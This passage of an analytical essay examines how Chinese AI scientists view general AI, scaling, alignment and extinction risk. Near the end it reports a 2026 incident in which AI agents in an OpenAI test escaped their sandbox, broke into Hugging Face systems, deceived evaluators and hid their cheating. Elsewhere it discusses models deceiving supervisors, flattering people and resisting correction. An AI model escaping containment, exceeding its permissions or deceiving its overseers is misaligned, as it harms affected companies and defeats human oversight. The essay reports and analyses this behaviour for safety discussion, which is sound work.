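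Zhu also has close ties to the state. He is a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body, and the Party and government named him a National Model Worker in 2025. BIGAI's safety laboratory says it has given expert advice on China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which require AI services to uphold the core socialist values. These ties don't prove that Zhu designed his agent to spread ideology, but BIGAI would be in a weak position to refuse if the government asked it to give the agent particular values.

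Political control also doesn't depend on Zhu's architecture. The rules apply to language models, and Chinese companies already train theirs to avoid subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Users sometimes get around this, which supports Hannas and colleagues' view that language models are harder to censor completely. Built-in values might be more effective because they would affect what an agent does as well as what it will discuss.

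Suppose a household robot hears a grandfather complain about a local official. Its values include the family's privacy and the good order of society, and the weight given to each determines whether it reports the remark. In principle, a family could check these weights before buying the robot, which they couldn't do with a language model because its values aren't listed explicitly. But this helps only if the developer publishes the weights and lets the family change them, and BIGAI hasn't published the weights for Tong Tong.

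This question matters more if agents are as dependable as Zhu wants. An agent that keeps its values under pressure can resist a criminal who wants to misuse it, but it can also resist a family that wants more privacy or a later government that wants to undo an earlier one's choices.

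## What do the proponents expect about the dangers and timing of general AI?

Song-Chun Zhu, Zhang Bo, Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun disagree about when general AI will arrive and what it will be like, although none of them thinks that larger language models alone are the right way to get there. Zeng warns of human extinction, while Zhu considers talk of extinction one of the industry's mistaken ideas. Only Huang appears to have given dates for what he expects.

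### Song-Chun Zhu

Zhu's definition makes it hard to ask when general AI will arrive. In the CGTN interview that Geopolitechs transcribed, he called Tong Tong "really the first AGI agent". By that account, general AI already exists at the level of a small child and only has to develop further. Zhu doesn't appear to have said when it will be able to do most of what adult minds can do. If Tong Tong's mental age rose by one year each year from the five or six that BIGAI claimed in March 2026, it would reach 18 in about 2038 or 2039. This is not Zhu's forecast, though, and no published test supports the starting ages.

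His rejection of scaling doesn't supply a date either. Someone who thinks one road leads nowhere may still expect to arrive soon by another.

In his speech of July 19, 2026, Zhu said that public opinion swings between a story in which AI can do everything and one in which it wipes everyone out. He said that AI was not yet in large-scale industrial use, and that much of its real impact on society came from media publicity and hype. He takes more seriously people's fear that agents will replace or marginalize them, and the questions they have begun to ask about what their lives are for. He expects agents to change the structure of society, its values and people's understanding of themselves. He wants China to decide for itself what general AI is, how to build it and how to live with it.

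Zhu doesn't consider it dangerous for an agent to have its own goals, and he relies on the agent's values to keep those goals acceptable. His plan therefore depends heavily on solving the problem of agents that resist correction.

### Zhang Bo

Zhang was worried about controlling much simpler systems before ChatGPT existed. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent scientists, quotes a speech he gave at a 2022 internet conference in Wuzhen, in eastern China. He said people had expected to lose control of machines only when machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. His concern was how hard neural networks are to control. The classifier that mistook the Alps for a dog is an example.

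At that time, Zhang named algorithmic bias and fraud with deepfakes (fake videos and recordings of real people) as present dangers. He dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons, but this was before models could break into computer systems by themselves.

He separates deliberate misuse from accidents because they need different responses. He recommends laws and public pressure against misuse. To prevent accidents, he wants thorough testing, supervision from research through use, and remedies prepared in advance. He also calls for international standards that serve all of humanity and allow for different moral views.

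Zhang, too, has warned about machines smarter than people. He expects people to lose control of them, and he has said that AI with "subjective consciousness" could have catastrophic consequences. Logogram thinks he probably means lasting goals, awareness of one's own situation and strategic planning. That reading makes his warning easier to defend, because a machine with these traits could cause a disaster whether or not it felt anything.

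He also argues that people who want intelligent machines can't have complete control over them and must allow "a certain degree of freedom and initiative". This is hard to reconcile with his own program's promise of AI that is both more capable and more controllable. Explicit knowledge might let people see what a machine was doing without giving them the power to stop it.

Zhang doesn't appear to have named a year for general AI. He said in January 2026 that machines able to bear responsibility would be technically very difficult to build, which suggests he doesn't think they are close. Most of his warnings concern systems that already exist, so they don't depend on when general AI arrives. According to Logogram, he is a chief scientist at the security company RealAI, which gives him a commercial reason to stress the weaknesses of AI systems.

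### Zeng Yi and super co-alignment

Zeng denies that language models think or understand, but thinks AI could end humanity. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains how he can hold both views.

They start from the philosophy of Wang Yangming, whom Zhu also cites. They write that a model contains neither good nor evil before training. Training on human data introduces both, and developers then use human feedback to teach the model to tell them apart. But they argue that knowing good from evil requires understanding, which requires thinking, which in turn requires a sense of self, and that current AI has no sense of self. They conclude that feedback can't make a language model moral.

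This argument doesn't limit what such a model can do. Zeng and colleagues define superintelligence by its cognitive performance. Despite Zeng's brain-inspired approach, they expect it to need many parameters and a lot of data. They point out that models already deceive and flatter people. They also cite the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company leaders called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

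"Superalignment" is OpenAI's term for getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intentions. Human feedback won't be enough for this, because people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. One idea is to have weaker AI supervise stronger AI. In an experiment that Zeng and colleagues cite, researchers trained GPT-4 using supervision from a GPT-2-level model and recovered much of GPT-4's ability. Zeng and colleagues object that a stronger model could deceive its supervisor, and that a superintelligence might refuse to keep learning from a weaker one.

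Their own proposal, super co-alignment, combines outside oversight with an inner moral sense. The oversight would include automated tests that find situations in which a system's values differ from people's, trace the cause and correct it. People would set limits that the system must never cross and make the final decisions.

Developers would cultivate the moral sense while AI is still weak enough to control, much as parents teach a child. The machine would first learn to perceive its body, remember its experiences and recognize the effects of its actions. It would then use its own experience to imagine what others feel. For example, a robot that had learned what a fall does to its body might recognize that a child on a wobbly stool is in danger. Zeng and colleagues expect such empathy to grow into moral intuition and then moral reasoning.

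The "co-" in the name means that people would have to change too. Zeng and colleagues see no reason why general AI or superintelligence would keep to conventional human values. They expect such systems to ask for privacy, dignity and the right to exist, so people and machines would work out common values together. Under their first list of principles, people should respect the privacy of AI, and AI should be empathetic, altruistic and safe.

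A machine needs to guess what people think in order to feel empathy, but it can use the same ability to manipulate them. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and want outside oversight as a safeguard, yet they start from the premise that people can't effectively oversee a superintelligence. If they are right, safety depends almost entirely on the machine's moral sense, and overseers couldn't be sure that it was genuine. The evidence that machines can acquire a moral sense comes from early experiments in which agents put others' interests before their own. Zeng and colleagues admit that nothing guarantees harmony and that failure on either side would mean failure overall.

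Zeng spoke more bluntly at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on July 4, 2026. He said AI could replace humans and cause their extinction because people haven't found a way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses, according to 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) ("Zeng Yi: The risk that AI replaces humans and causes their extinction has always existed"). He added that no AI will ever be completely safe, so people should never let it make decisions for them.

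This is hard to reconcile with a future in which machines help to choose society's values. The two are consistent if the rule applies only to today's systems, since Zeng and colleagues reserve the joint design of values for AI at or above human level. But people would then start negotiating values with machines just when the machines had become powerful enough to ignore them.

Three weeks later, Zeng gave a more specific reason to expect trouble. His team had listed 176 types of bad human behavior and had so far seen fewer than 30 of them in large models, according to 中国新闻网's *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* (2026) ("AI safety risks stand out as experts discuss getting AI to do good"). He thinks the models learn such behavior from human text and that many of the risks therefore have yet to appear. The numbers depend on how the team categorized the behavior, and some types may never appear. Still,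 his reasoning applies to any system that learns from human writing, including one with no understanding.

Zeng and colleagues give no year for general AI or superintelligence.

### Huang Tiejun's levels

Huang wrote in 2015 about machines that surpass the human brain and saw no fundamental barrier to building one. According to Logogram, he hoped a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people but admitted he didn't know whether they would meet angels or devils.

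He presented a scale of AI development at BAAI's 2024 conference and went through it again in June 2026. The table follows 环球网's account.

| Level | What AI is like | When | Danger or consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its cognition is below the human level | Already past | People misuse it, by mistake or on purpose |
| 1 | Its cognition is superhuman | Now | People must choose between giving up effort ("lying flat") and trusting AI rationally |
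| 2 | Its body is superhuman too | Around 2035 | People can no longer control it physically |
| 3 | Perception and cognition combine to produce consciousness | No date | The "rise of the machines" |
| 4 | It is aware of itself | No date | Humans may become an inferior species |
| 5 | It no longer depends on human knowledge or the brain's design | No date | It may explore the universe alone |

Huang's claim about the present is true of some abilities, such as proving theorems, but not of others, such as continual learning. He doesn't equate superhuman cognition with general AI. Logogram finds that he has consistently expected general AI around 2045. In 2024 he said that within 20 years AI would perceive the world as people do, be able to do anything they can do, and work orders of magnitude faster.

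Together, his forecasts imply that AI will escape people's physical control about ten years before it can do everything people can. This is possible, since a machine could overpower people without matching them in every way. It would also leave little time to correct mistakes. But he has no evidence that the levels must come in this order. An agent that can plan and break into computers could get out of control at Level 1, without a body or consciousness.

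In a 2021 paper, Huang and six co-authors traced the risks of general AI to models that people can't interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machine consciousness that people can't control. They recommended explicit rules limiting what a system may do, and monitoring that interrupts any action contrary to the system's intended values. They warned that good behavior in early tests wouldn't show that a more capable system was reliable, because it could change its strategy. If AI began to improve itself rapidly without human control, they expected a catastrophe by default.

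They also concluded that general AI should serve people passively and shouldn't learn on its own initiative. Zhu wants almost the opposite, an agent that looks for its own tasks and keeps developing its values.

Logogram rightly finds parts of the paper confused. The paper uses "consciousness" sometimes to mean a humanlike way of learning that developers should aim for, and sometimes to mean the quality that lets a machine escape control. It also recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give machines human values, then says that imitating the evolution of those values is extremely difficult.

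Huang's advice, or at least its emphasis, has changed since then. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing models more powerful than GPT-4. Later he argued for speeding up defenses rather than slowing AI down, which he compared to building a stronger shield instead of blunting a spear that is too sharp. He has called for investing as much in dealing with the risks as in development, though he doubts this will happen. Logogram notes that BAAI itself hasn't produced much safety research. Huang also thinks general AI could protect human civilization and carry it into space.

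### Does doubt about scaling make people worry less?

Doubt about scaling can push back the expected date of general AI, but it doesn't have to. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone gives scaling a 40% chance of producing general AI by 2035 and all other methods together a 10% chance. If these outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.6 \times 0.9 = 46\%$. Someone who rules out scaling without raising their estimate for the other methods now gives general AI a 10% chance by that date. But someone who rules it out because they have found a better design may give that design a 40% chance, so their expected date hardly changes.

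Huang's forecasts suggest that his predicted date for general AI never depended much on language models. In 2015 he expected it on analog hardware in about 2045, and in 2024, after ChatGPT's release, he gave nearly the same year. The 2021 paper also predicted that within 20 years researchers would be able to analyze brains in much more detail and design new networks from what they learned. The success of language models seems to have changed his view of what AI can already do more than his view of when it will fully match people.

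Researchers who doubt that scaling will lead to general AI may also focus on present dangers. Zhang's main safety warnings are the same as his technical objections to neural networks: people can't explain, predict or control them. He has warned about superintelligence as well as fraud and accidents.

Another possibility is that a scientist who believes in a safer design stops worrying about catastrophe. Zhu's views fit this pattern but Zeng's don't, and the two disagree sharply about extinction despite having similar ideas about what to build. Zeng doesn't assume that other developers will wait for machines with empathy. If one of them builds a large model without any moral sense first, it could cause a catastrophe even if Zeng's approach would have been safe.

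People who work on large models also take the models' risks seriously. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should improve at the same rate as capability. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the angle of the line on a graph of safety against capability. According to Logogram, his laboratory has done much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

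Zeng's case shows that rejecting language models as true intelligence doesn't always reduce alarm, but four skeptics are too few to show how common each combination of views is. Their jobs may explain their statements as well as their theories do. Zeng heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing, and Zhu runs one that builds agents with their own goals. Logogram points out that Chinese experts usually avoid contradicting Party guidelines in public. But the skeptics made many of these statements in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they probably weren't trying to reassure foreigners. A survey could reveal more if it gave many researchers the same definition of general AI and asked each of them separate questions about scaling, dates and dangers.

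### Agents that broke out in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) ("How can countries guard the boundaries together when AI oversteps them?"), a report on the page of the local broadcaster 青州广电, the agents deceived the evaluators and tried to hide their cheating. Nobody had told the agents to do any of this.

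In an interview for the report, Zeng explained the incident much as he had explained his list of bad behavior. He said AI has learned from the internet's many examples of people using immoral means to solve problems, and nobody had effectively taught the agents not to do the same. He said the agents didn't intend to hurt anyone but used unacceptable means, and he called this the true risk of AI.

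He thinks that better isolation, internal safeguards and outside supervision could prevent most such incidents, and that AI will stay under human control if people prepare for the risks. He wants neutral organizations between companies and governments to look for problems that the companies miss. He also wants every agent to have its own identity so that investigators can trace what it did, and he wants people to keep making some decisions themselves.

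The incident doesn't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. Zheng Youde (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* ("How China and the US can cooperate to keep AI from getting out of control"), distinguishes between what agents have done, how likely they are to do it again, and what governments should do about it. Zheng argues that break-outs in tests are facts but don't prove that AI in general is out of control. Zheng suspects that American companies may also use safety warnings to gain a competitive advantage, but says that dismissing all such warnings as hype plays down what has already happened. This also answers part of Zhu's speech, since a warning can be true even if the industry profits from stories about extinction.

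OpenAI's agents were pursuing a goal people had given them. By Zhu's criteria they weren't general AI, because they had no values of their own, but they still found harmful methods that nobody had suggested. A skeptic who expects serious danger only from general AI, and defines general AI by its inner values, could easily underestimate the danger from such systems.

A simple calculation shows how large this error could be. Let $V$ stand for a future in which the most capable AI has its own values, and $W$ for one in which equally capable AI has none. If $p_V$ and $p_W$ are the chances that people lose control in each case, the total risk from such systems is

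$$P(\text{loss of control}) = P(V)\,p_V + P(W)\,p_W$$

Suppose $V$ has a probability of 10% and $p_V$ is 50%, while $W$ has a probability of 30% and $p_W$ is 20%. The total is $5\% + 6\% = 11\%$. Refusing to call the systems in $W$ general AI doesn't change that total, but someone who then leaves them out will count only 5%. If that person also trusts built-in values enough to lower $p_V$ to 10%, the estimate falls to 1%.

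Zhu hasn't published an estimate of the risk, and he has his own worries about large models. But his definition of general AI and his confidence in built-in values would both lower any estimate he made. People who worry only about language models can make the opposite mistake of overlooking the risks of an agent like the one BIGAI wants to build.
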